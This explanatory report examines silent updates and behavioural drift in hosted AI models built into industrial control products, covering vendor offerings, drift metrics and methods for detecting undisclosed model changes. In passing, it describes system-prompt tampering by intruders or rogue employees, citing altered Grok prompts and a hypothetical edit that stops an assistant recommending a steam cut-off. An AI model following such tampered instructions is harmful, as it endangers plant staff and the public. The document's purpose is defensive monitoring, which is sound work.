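# Silent model updates in industrial process control and the problem of behavioural drift

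## How plants are controlled and where hosted models come in

Industrial process control keeps a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or drinking water treatment, at conditions engineers have chosen. Instruments measure the process, computers compare the measurements with target values, and valves, pumps and heaters correct the difference. The industry calls these computers and their networks operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the company's office computers.

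Since about 2024, the companies that sell control systems have been adding AI models to them, mainly models that forecast faults and language models that answer operators' questions. Some run on hardware inside the plant. Others are hosted models, which run on another company's servers and are reached over a network. That company can retrain, reconfigure or replace the model, and the plant may find out late or never. A silent update is a change that nobody discloses with a named version and a date. The plant may then see behavioural drift, where the same inputs produce different answers over time. How much this matters depends on where in the plant the model is used and what it can control.

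### One reactor, from sensor to valve

Suppose a liquid is meant to react at 80 °C in a tank heated by a steam jacket (the figures are invented for illustration). A thermometer measures the liquid's temperature, and a transmitter converts the reading into an electric current between 4 milliamperes, for 0 °C, and 20 milliamperes, for 150 °C. A reading of 78 °C becomes about 12.3 milliamperes. A controller converts the current back to a temperature and subtracts it from the setpoint, the temperature it tries to hold. The setpoint here is 80 °C, so the error is 2 °C.

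Most controllers in process plants turn the error into a valve position by some version of one rule:

u = u₀ + K × (e + (1/T) × ∫ e dt)

Here u is the valve opening in percent, u₀ the opening at the start, e the error, K the gain and T the integral time. Suppose the steam valve is 40 percent open, K is 5 percent per degree and T is ten minutes. An error of 2 °C opens the valve to 50 percent at once. If the error persists, the integral term adds another 10 percentage points over the next ten minutes. Compressed air moves the valve stem, more steam enters the jacket, the liquid warms, and the thermometer measures the new temperature. This cycle, called a control loop, repeats, often once a second or faster. Engineers choose K and T to suit the particular tank and valve. Badly chosen values make the temperature swing around the setpoint or approach it too slowly.

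The controller may be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs one fixed program over and over. Large plants more often use a distributed control system (DCS), in which many controllers share a network with the screens in a control room. An operator there watches hundreds of such loops and can change a setpoint, or switch a loop to manual and position the valve directly.

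The same tank also has a safety instrumented system, with its own thermometer, logic and shut-off valve on the steam line. Its only function is to shut off the steam if the liquid passes a limit, say 95 °C. Engineers keep it separate from the DCS so that a DCS fault cannot disable it. Because it does nothing below its limit, it will not respond if the reactor sits at 86 °C all night and the batch is ruined.

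### The levels of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from 0 at the machinery to 5 at the head office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, used these levels in joint guidance in December 2025 to sort the kinds of AI that industrial sites use or might use.

| Level | What sits there | On the example reactor | AI uses that the agencies list |
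|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Thermometer, steam valve | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The controller that positions the valve | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help to keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision, including the DCS and its screens | The operator's display and setpoint | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
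| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the historian that stores past readings | A year of temperature records | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Production orders, energy costs | Large language models and AI agents for workflow and data analysis |

The agencies observe that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the OT network. The products of 2026 fit this pattern only loosely, because several suppliers now put an LLM beside the DCS.

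The levels also do not specify who owns the computers. A recommendation can appear on a level 2 screen even if the model that produced it runs in a data centre owned by neither the plant nor the maker of its control system.

### What a hosted model consists of

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers set by training. A language model has billions of them. To run the model, serving software loads the weights onto processors, groups incoming requests, sets the precision of the arithmetic and, in a language model, picks each next fragment of text, usually with some randomness. Most applications built on language models also have a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of every request. The automation supplier, the company that builds the model into a control product, would normally write this prompt, for instance to limit answers to the plant's own procedures.

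A snapshot is one fixed version of the model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. Suppose a reactor operator asks why the temperature is slowly rising. The supplier's application gathers the last hour of readings, adds the system prompt and sends the request to the provider with a model name. If that name is an alias, the provider's software looks up the snapshot it currently points to, runs it and returns a paragraph of text. When the operator asks the same question a month later, any or all of the snapshot, the serving software and the system prompt may have changed. The operator would see a different answer but couldn't tell from it which of them had changed.

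The model provider trains or serves the model, the automation supplier builds it into a product, and the plant owner runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. Different companies can train and serve the same model, as when OpenAI trains a model and Microsoft serves it from its Azure cloud. Honeywell is one of the largest automation suppliers. According to Google, Honeywell uses Google's language models and Vertex AI service to build AI agents for Forge, a Honeywell platform that draws on data from its installed equipment.

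The plant owner usually has a contract with the automation supplier but not with the model provider, so the supplier, as well as the provider, can change the model. Software firms outside heavy industry sometimes say openly that they may do this. Embarcadero's *AI Model Builder FAQs*, written for users of a database design tool, names OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the current model and adds that "we may change this at any time". A database designer can accept that condition, but it would be more serious in the manual for a reactor.

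### Advice, setpoints and valves

A model can affect the reactor in three ways, and they differ in what stands between its output and the steam.

A hosted model can advise the operator. For example, it might display a forecast that a tank will overheat in ten minutes and a suggestion to lower the setpoint to 78 °C. The operator decides whether to make the change. A bad suggestion affects the plant only if the operator accepts it, which is more likely when the operator is new or handling forty alarms.

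A hosted model can change setpoints, which engineers call supervisory control. The model writes a value such as 78 °C directly into the distributed control system (DCS), and the ordinary controller still works out the valve position. Engineers can put hard limits around the setpoint, for example 75 to 82 °C. The model can then choose any value within those limits, and the DCS will refuse anything outside them.

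A model can also replace the controller's rule by moving the actuator directly. A hosted model is poorly suited to this because every correction would depend on a network connection. Delay is a smaller obstacle. A large tank warms slowly enough to tolerate a wait of several seconds, but flow and pressure loops generally need faster corrections. None of the suppliers discussed below documents a hosted model that controls an actuator directly.

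Some products are close to the boundary between advice and control. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* describes a Honeywell product that lets the operator pick from a list of likely actions and start one "with a single click". This is still advice, since a person chooses, but the model draws up the list and the operator has little time for second thoughts.

### What suppliers sell in 2026

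Suppliers readily describe the role of their models. They are less consistent about where the models run.

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is an advisory product within the company's Experion DCS that forecasts trouble before an alarm sounds and suggests a response. Honeywell (2024) described its partnership with the oil company Chevron as work on AI that assists human operators in refining. Honeywell (2025) then reported a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that cracks the heaviest residue of crude oil into lighter products and solid coke. By the company's preliminary figures, the assistant forecast five potential events there, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Five events is a small sample, and the announcement doesn't include the number of false warnings or missed events, so the assistant's accuracy can't be estimated from it.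 After Honeywell (2026) announced the commercial launch in March, Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gave an average lead time of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilot phase at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

Honeywell's *Experion Operations Assistant* does not appear to be a hosted model. In a July 2025 brochure of the same name, the company promises that data stays on site without cloud storage. According to the brochure, a senior operator or other expert reviews each analysis and recommended action, and only approved ones reach the operator.

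Experion Cognition, which Honeywell introduced in June 2026, is more directly involved in control. Honeywell (2026) described it as making "recommendations and automated decisions" and demonstrated it live at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The company planned to start selling it in the third quarter of that year. Its president of process automation spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but in the same announcement Honeywell called the Ruwais installation a proof of concept and reported no measured results from it, only potential gains in efficiency and reliability. The announcement does not specify where the models run.

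In a conference talk, Colin Hams, a Honeywell offering manager, described how Experion Cognition works in general. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), the platform uses small language models on a dedicated machine in the plant, normally at level 3, and needs no cloud connection. It can act in closed loop, that is, without waiting for a person. In the article's example, a sensor's reading has moved away from the true value but stayed inside its alarm limits, and the software can replace the reading with a calculated one. In the reactor, this would change the temperature value the controller uses, without directly changing the setpoint or the valve. If the calculated value were 2 °C too low, the controller would add steam to a tank that was already hot enough. For practical purposes, the software is part of supervisory control, since the ordinary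 controller still positions the valve.

The language model in Experion Cognition converts a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, and the plant's experts verify each one before operators can use it. Hams said the system does not generate these instructions "on the fly at runtime". Changing the language model would therefore affect procedures converted afterwards, but not instructions already approved. Control Global also lists early field use of parts of the platform: alarm guidance at Chevron, warnings of steam disturbances at TotalEnergies, and a trial of the sensor and anomaly agents at ADNOC Gas in late 2025.

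ABB, the Swiss-based automation and electrification company, offers the clearest example of a hosted model. Its Genix suite collects data from a customer's plants, and Genix Copilot lets staff ask questions about that data in ordinary language. According to Microsoft's *ABB embraces Azure OpenAI Service to help make industrial sector leaner* (2024), the Copilot runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, and Genix delivers its insights from a cloud that runs on Azure. ABB names GPT-4 as an example of the models the Copilot uses. OpenAI and Microsoft supply the model, ABB builds it into a product, and the plant owner uses that product.

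Genix Copilot has an advisory role. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks about carbon emissions across all its plants, and the Copilot answers, warns that one plant will soon exceed its cap and recommends steps to avoid that. Microsoft's page cites customer savings of "up to 35%" in operations and maintenance, while ABB's *Genix APM Copilot transforms asset performance with AI* (2025) puts the figure for Genix Copilot at up to 30 percent. These figures deserve caution because neither page describes a baseline or a sample of plants.

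That second page describes a newer component for maintaining equipment such as turbines and compressors. It can draft maintenance work orders and trigger corrective actions within the maintenance software, which is well removed from direct control of the process. ABB advertises that the component works with several language models and can run in the cloud, on the customer's premises or both. A plant owner therefore cannot tell from the product's name which model it uses or where it runs, and has to ask about the particular installation. ABB has kept its link to Microsoft, which describes Genix as using agents and models from its Foundry Agent Service. ABB (2026) named Azure and Foundry again at that year's Hannover trade fair.

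Emerson, an American supplier whose Ovation control system runs power stations and waterworks, took the opposite course with its first language-model product. The data sheet, *Ovation Virtual Advisor*, specifies open-source language models, including Meta's Llama 3, on a dedicated server that Emerson supplies. *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, also from Emerson, confirms that the models stay on the premises. The product answers questions about the control system and suggests fixes for faults in it.

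Emerson says on its product page that local AI "ensures deterministic behavior", but warns in the data sheet that generated content may vary and may contain errors. In the data sheet, it also describes an advisor that improves continuously from feedback and new data, with software updates that subscribers download. A model on site can therefore change too, but the plant's own staff upload the documents and have the chance to decide when to install an update.

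It is unclear where Emerson's newer products run. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five Ovation AI Agents for launch in the autumn, with 28 more planned. One diagnoses why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, and another looks for badly tuned control loops and sends recommendations to engineers. The agents monitor the plant without being prompted but act only with human approval, so their role is advisory. Emerson describes them as embedded in the Ovation platform, which suggests that they run locally but does not confirm it.

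Emerson (2026) launched AVA, a platform from its industrial software business AspenTech, in May with four advisors that draw on large language models. The data can come from cloud, edge and on-site systems, but where the models run is even less clear than for the previous systems, because Emerson did not say. AVA has a public demonstration website, but a refinery's installation may run the models elsewhere.

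AVA works alongside software that already performs supervisory control. Aspen DMC3 is a controller that adjusts many variables of a process unit together, using a mathematical model of how each affects the others, and Aspen GDOT optimises across several units in closed loop. AspenTech's *AVA* describes an advisor that explains GDOT's decisions and makes recommendations within its limits. *Leverage Industrial AI to Enable Operators and Engineers*, also from AspenTech, describes a version that ranks possible control actions for people who run DMC3. Language models do not drive either system, but an operator who relaxes one constraint because of such advice may shift dozens of setpoints, whereas advice on the example reactor would shift one.

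Suppliers are also adding models to the engineering and planning work that precedes control. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that AVA agents are coming to Aspen's simulation and production planning software. A week earlier, Siemens (2026) launched an agent that explains, checks and writes control logic for its PCS 7 DCS. Such a model does not act on the running plant, but the logic it drafts may stay in a controller for twenty years.

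On this evidence, the products closest to the control loop run inside the plant, and the one that public documents clearly show running off site advises people. However, it is unknown where the Ovation agents and AVA run, and commercial pressure favours more autonomy. Vimal Kapur, chief executive of Honeywell (now Honeywell Technologies), presents AI as the remedy for refineries and other sites where people can no longer keep up with the exceptions, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*.

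### Equipment that stays as commissioned

Before a new reactor starts up, engineers commission it by checking each sensor against a reference, opening and closing each valve, tuning each control loop, and deliberately driving the safety system past its limit to confirm that it shuts off the steam. The plant owner relies on the records of these tests as evidence that the reactor is safe to run, but the records are valid only while the equipment remains as tested. Parts wear, so maintenance crews recalibrate and replace them on a schedule. Deliberate changes to the equipment first go through a formal review called management of change.

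All of this assumes that the plant has physical control of its equipment. When a manufacturer releases a better steam valve, the old one stays on the pipe until a fitter removes it. But a provider can replace a hosted model in a remote data centre during a night shift without changing anything on the control room screen. If an owner tested an assistant on thirty past alarms in March, the results are evidence about the model in use at that time, which may since have been replaced.

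Automation suppliers know that AI software and control systems age at different speeds. Honeywell therefore built Experion Cognition in separate software containers, and Hams told the conference that customers need to take up new AI capabilities "without impacting your control system". This separation protects the controller's program from changes in the AI software, but those changes can still affect the operator's decisions, because the operator acts on what the software displays.

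## What counts as a silent update and as behavioural drift

Silent updates and behavioural drift can each occur without the other. A provider can replace a snapshot without telling anyone, and the new one may give the same advice about the example reactor as the old one. A version announced months ahead may give different advice on half the alarms.

### Changes without a name and a date

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what model providers disclose once a model is in service. It gives two different definitions of a silent update. In the main text, a silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience and that nobody discloses publicly. In the table of terms used for the paper's scoring, it is any change in behaviour or in the system without a disclosure that links it to a named version and an effective date.

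Under the main-text definition, someone has to judge whether the effect was material. In practice this would be the provider, which doesn't know what the plant uses the model for. An update that shortens answers by a fifth may be trivial to most customers, but in a plant it could remove the reminder to check a drain valve. The table's definition avoids this judgement because it only requires checking whether a notice gives a version and a date. It covers many changes that would never affect anyone, but a definition that is too broad is better for a plant than one that is too narrow, because an owner can only judge whether a change matters after learning that it happened.

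Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. The reactor examples below are invented.

| Layer | What can change | Possible effect on an assistant for the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training; distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one); quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) | It recommends 76 °C where it used to recommend 78 °C |
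| System | The system prompt; classifiers that screen requests and answers; routing, which picks a model for each request; retrieval, which finds documents to add to the request; the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments; available tools; the computing budget per answer | It quotes an outdated procedure because retrieval now returns a different document |
| Surface | Differences between the provider's chatbot and its API, the interface that other software calls; a switch of model in mid-session | An engineer tests questions in the public chatbot and gets answers that the control-room product would not give |

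Rules for AI concentrate on the model layer, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, while many changes occur in the system layer. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had caused this by lowering the default amount of reasoning, introducing a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and adding a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. None of this affected the API. An automation supplier's product, like Claude Code, sits between the API and the user, so a provider could truthfully tell a plant that the model had not changed even when the assistant had started answering differently.

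### Drift as a probability

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give behavioural drift a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)], with x drawn from X

X is a stated set of inputs, x is one of them, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions of the system produce for x. D is the probability that these outcomes differ. Suppose an engineer replays 200 recorded alarms from the reactor through both versions and sorts each answer into "no action", "lower the setpoint" or "call an engineer". If the two versions' answers fall into different categories for 12 alarms, D is 6 percent on that set.

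D depends heavily on how answers are categorised. A change from "lower the setpoint to 78 °C" to "lower it to 70 °C" stays within one category, so it does not affect D. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise scoring the content of answers separately. Comparing answers word for word would count every rephrasing as drift. For the reactor, a workable rule might treat two recommended setpoints as different when they are more than 1 °C apart. D also does not measure whether answers get better or worse, so an update that corrects ten mistakes raises it as much as one that introduces ten.

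Researchers who study classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, have long measured the same quantity under the name churn. Accuracy scores are a poor substitute because they don't show how often two models disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example in which one model is right on 90 percent of cases and its successor on 91 percent. If the successor gets the same 90 percent right and one percent more, the two disagree on 1 percent of cases. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 19 percent, including 9 percent of all cases that the predecessor got right and the successor gets wrong. This is the maximum possible disagreement, since *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

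### Why the choice of inputs decides the answer

Suppose that 190 of the 200 alarms are routine and 10 come from nights when the reaction began to generate dangerous heat. The new version agrees with the old one on every routine alarm but differs on eight of the ten dangerous ones. D is then 4 percent on the full set, zero on the routine alarms and 80 percent on the dangerous ones. Plant managers who saw only the first figure might well approve the update. Abbas and colleagues want test results broken down by severity because a tiny average loss can fall entirely on rare, serious cases.

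Experiments on real models show the same dependence. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on six serving programs with the same hardware and settings. For one model, Qwen3 30B, the best and worst scores differed by 0.09 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and by 5.3 points on a set of science questions. Someone who tested only the mathematics would have concluded that the serving software made no difference.

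One commercial example is Anthropic's instruction to its models to give shorter answers. Several weeks of internal tests showed no sign of harm, and the company released the instruction on 16 April. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company had tested in good faith, but its original test inputs happened not to include the kind that was affected.

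Testers can also choose inputs that exaggerate a change. With randomness turned down, a language model picks whichever next fragment of text scores highest, so a small change to the weights doesn't alter the output if the leading fragment is far ahead. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which two fragments almost tie, which they call border inputs. Even a minute change to the weights can alter the output on these prompts. Border inputs are good for detecting that something has changed, but they are a bad measure of how much the change matters to a reactor, because they are selected for sensitivity alone. To measure that, X has to resemble the situations the plant will meet and include enough dangerous ones to affect the result.

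### Other reasons why answers change

An operator who notices odd advice may be seeing something other than an update.

The cause may be data drift, in which the inputs change but the model stays the same. ASD's ACSC (2025), in guidance on securing the data behind AI systems, describes it as a shift in the statistical properties of the input data away from those of the training data. If the plant starts buying raw material from a new source and the liquid heats more slowly, an unchanged forecasting model may warn of overheating that doesn't happen. Retraining the model on recent data is a reasonable fix.

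In sensor drift, the process stays the same but the instrument's readings become inaccurate. For example, if a reactor's thermometer ages and reads 2 °C low, the model's advice will suit a reactor 2 °C cooler than the real one. Recalibrating the thermometer fixes this. Retraining the model would make the problem worse by fitting it to the faulty readings.

Random sampling can make a model's answers vary without any change to the model. An operator might ask the same question twice within a minute and read "lower the setpoint to 78 °C", then "hold at 80 °C and inspect the steam valve". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", an unfortunate name because nothing has changed over time. Its advice to measure this variation before judging anything else is sound. If one version gives different answers on repeat runs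 for 5 percent of replayed alarms, a 6 percent disagreement between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a change. The sources of variation are hard to separate in practice. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) attributes about 39 percent of the variance in test scores under default settings to the serving software itself, and the other 61 percent to sampling and each program's own defaults combined.

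Tampering differs from a legitimate update only in being unauthorised. If an intruder edits the system prompt so that the assistant never recommends cutting the steam, D rises just as it would after an authorised edit. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok, through rogue employees or bad updates. A user would struggle to tell from the replies alone which of the two was responsible.

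If readings recorded in March produce different answers when replayed in June, beyond the usual random variation, something in the model service has changed, because the raw material and the thermometer play no part in the replay. The replay must reproduce the whole input, including whatever the software adds. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that Llama 3.2's standard template inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the date alone caused up to 37.6 percent of prompts to diverge in comparisons that would otherwise have matched.

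### What guidance for plants means by drift

CISA and ASD's ACSC list "AI model drift" among the risks to plants. They describe it as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, and add that changes to the production process can affect performance. This is data drift, and the remedies suit it: monitoring the model and continuing to refine it with new data from the plant.

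Those remedies are poorly suited to a supplier's change. A plant usually cannot retrain a hosted model, and retraining on fresh data would not undo a new system prompt. Monitoring would help, but mostly after the altered advice had reached the control room. The agencies mention "model changes that impact safety and performance" once, in a passage on safe operating bounds. They also recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, which an engineer needs for a replay. A plant that followed the guidance fully would therefore have the right evidence, but little prompting to check it for a supplier's update.

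The speed of a behavioural change is weak evidence of its cause. The 2025 guidance from ASD's ACSC treats gradual change as a sign of data drift and abrupt change as a sign of a possible attack on the model. This could mislead a plant, because a provider that swaps snapshots overnight also causes an abrupt change, and a security team might spend days looking for an intruder. Updates are also not always abrupt. Anthropic's three changes reached different users on different schedules, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

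Researchers also use the term "drift" loosely. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists a provider's silent update and a shift in the inputs as two varieties of "Model Drift". An incident form with a single box for "Model Drift" would not show which of the two had occurred, and a plant needs to know that to decide whether to retrain the model or call the supplier.

### Cases that strain the definition

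Some providers document in general terms that the model behind a name will change. Google Cloud's *model versions* states that an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable version of a Gemini model and switches when a new one comes out. This warns customers that changes will come but not when, so each change still counts as silent unless the provider also publishes the version and the day. Providers can publish these details. Abraham and Bucknall, for example, traced the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese provider DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers could track these changes in the release notes but not from the name alone.

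A move to faster chips is harder to classify, because nobody has edited anything. Computers round after each addition, so the order of adding can alter a sum. In arithmetic that keeps two digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds back to 10, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there, but adding the two small numbers first gives 10.8, which rounds to 11. Different chips add in different orders. When two fragments of text nearly tie, rounding can determine which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ. Cooper and colleagues turned off randomness and ran three small models on three kinds of Nvidia chip. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips. Even on a single kind of chip, up to 25 percent of the texts varied with the way the software grouped requests.

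These figures count any difference in the text, including harmless rewording. Changing the software or hardware that runs the weights can also change the model's final answers. In one comparison by Pape and colleagues, two serving programs running the same weights disagreed on 27 percent of final answers to mathematics problems, though switching between programs with different default settings is a bigger change than moving to a new chip. An unannounced move to new chips is a silent update under the definition that requires a name and a date. Whether it also causes behavioural drift has to be measured on the plant's own cases. If a provider runs several kinds of chip at once and sends each request to whichever is free, there is no date to announce, and the variation belongs with random sampling.

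A stricter safety filter is easier to classify. Suppose an operator asks how to vent a toxic gas, and a new filter blocks the answer because it resembles instructions for causing harm. The operator now gets a refusal instead of an answer, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Abraham and Bucknall explicitly say that an undisclosed change to a safety classifier qualifies. They also note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies default content filtering that OpenAI's own API lacks. A plant that reaches a model through Azure, as users of ABB's Genix Copilot do, could therefore get a refusal that no OpenAI release note would explain.

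Finally, a notice can reach the automation supplier but not the plant owner. Suppose the provider tells the supplier that version B will replace version A on 1 March. The supplier tests B, adjusts its system prompt and switches over, but does not tell the plant owner the new version's name or the date of the change. Publishing the notice would not necessarily help, because an owner who does not know which model a product uses cannot tell that the notice applies to that product.

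A change is always silent to someone in particular. Abraham and Bucknall take the public as their reference, which suits their purpose, since regulators and outside researchers can act only on what they can see. For plant safety, the party that matters is the plant owner, who answers for the reactor, holds the test records that the change may have invalidated, and can order a review or switch the assistant off. Control-room operators need to know as well, but a message sent straight to the night shift would leave the decision to the people with the least time to make it. The owner also needs to hear in time to act. Anthropic published dates for all three of its changes, but only after it had reversed them. Notice that late would help a plant explain a failed batch but not prevent the failure.

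## How often hosted models change and how a user can tell

Few providers publish a full record of their changes. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who send a model the same requests at different times and compare the answers.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of generated programs that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

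*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* rejected that conclusion. The first version of the study had tested the model only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They argued that both versions were guessing and that the update had changed only which answer they guessed.

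Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the fall from 84 to 51 percent comes from this revised test. The March version got about 70 percent of the composites right, so it was not always guessing "prime". The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half would have been even and therefore easy to reject.

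The coding result came from formatting marks that the June version put around its programs, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. The programs had improved, but any software that ran them unedited would have failed.

The two versions were dated snapshots that customers could choose between, so none of this was a silent update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) wrongly describes the fall from 52 to 10 percent as happening "without any version change".

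### Tracking log probabilities

To detect a silent update, someone has to query the same endpoint repeatedly, meaning one model as served by one provider. Running full sets of test questions each time is expensive for anyone who monitors many models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

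Their own method needs a single token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. Before it picks a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities along with the answer. A probability of 50 percent becomes −0.69, and one of 5 percent becomes −3.0.

The monitoring software sends the letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities. They fluctuate a little even between identical requests, so the software repeats the request, averages the log probability of each candidate token, and compares the averages from two periods:

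S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods. Suppose three candidates average −0.7, −1.2 and −2.5 on Monday, and −0.9, −1.0 and −2.3 on Tuesday. Each has moved by 0.2, so S is 0.2. To test whether chance could produce a difference this large, the software pools the records from both days, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. If only 1 percent of the random splits give 0.2 or more, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a difference.

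A single letter can reveal a change in how a model handles a subject such as chemistry. This is because further training usually alters nearly all of a model's weights at least slightly, which affects its answers on unrelated subjects too.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five small models. They measured its performance by AUC, which is roughly the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. Log probability tracking reached 0.915, and a test that asked 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of extra training on one example, though it did worse on LoRA, a lighter form of training that changes the weights much less.

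Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year using log probabilities and $332 using the algebra questions. The difference matters to researchers who watch hundreds of endpoints. A refinery operator can easily afford $332, and would learn more from asking questions about its own process than from sending the letter "x".

### What 189 endpoints showed

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

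They could not confirm when a provider had changed something, so they set a strict rule. The software compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical candidate token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.2 in the example above would not have counted, so the study probably missed many small changes.

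| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Overall, this is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months. The changes are "suspected" because no provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

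Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights are fixed, but the company hosting a model can still change how it serves the model or redirect its name to another one.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so the figure of 34 changes out of 37 exaggerates the contrast with closed models. Rates are a fairer comparison. The first three providers in the table, which account for all the changes to closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint-year. The other seven had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.08 per endpoint-year.

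Even this lower rate is weak evidence about closed models in general. The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, and just 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten providers. The study can't show whether companies that hide log probabilities change their models more or less often than OpenAI does.

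OpenAI's record of zero changes is encouraging, but it covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes affected endpoints independently, a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year would be compatible with that record. The evidence is probably weaker than this, because one change to the serving software could affect all 19 endpoints at once. The rate may also differ when another company hosts OpenAI's models. Azure, which ABB's Genix Copilot uses to reach them, had two changes on four endpoints, at least one of them on GPT-4o. That is too few to establish a rate, but it is a reason to ask about the host as well as the model.

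A plant owner usually cannot run this test, but the automation supplier often can if the provider permits it. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them. A restriction like this makes monitoring more expensive but not impossible.

### When only the text is visible

If an API returns only text, a user can check for model changes with border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability. Chauvin and colleagues used these inputs to build a monitoring method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking).

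The method depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first against the second are:

e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

where T is the temperature. When the scores tie, the odds are even at any temperature. Now suppose an update raises the first score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1 the odds become 1.05 to 1, and it would take thousands of requests to notice. At 0.01 they become about 148 to 1, so an answer that used to alternate between two words becomes almost always the same word. If one token already leads by a full point, on the other hand, it wins practically every time at that temperature both before and after the update, and the change stays invisible.

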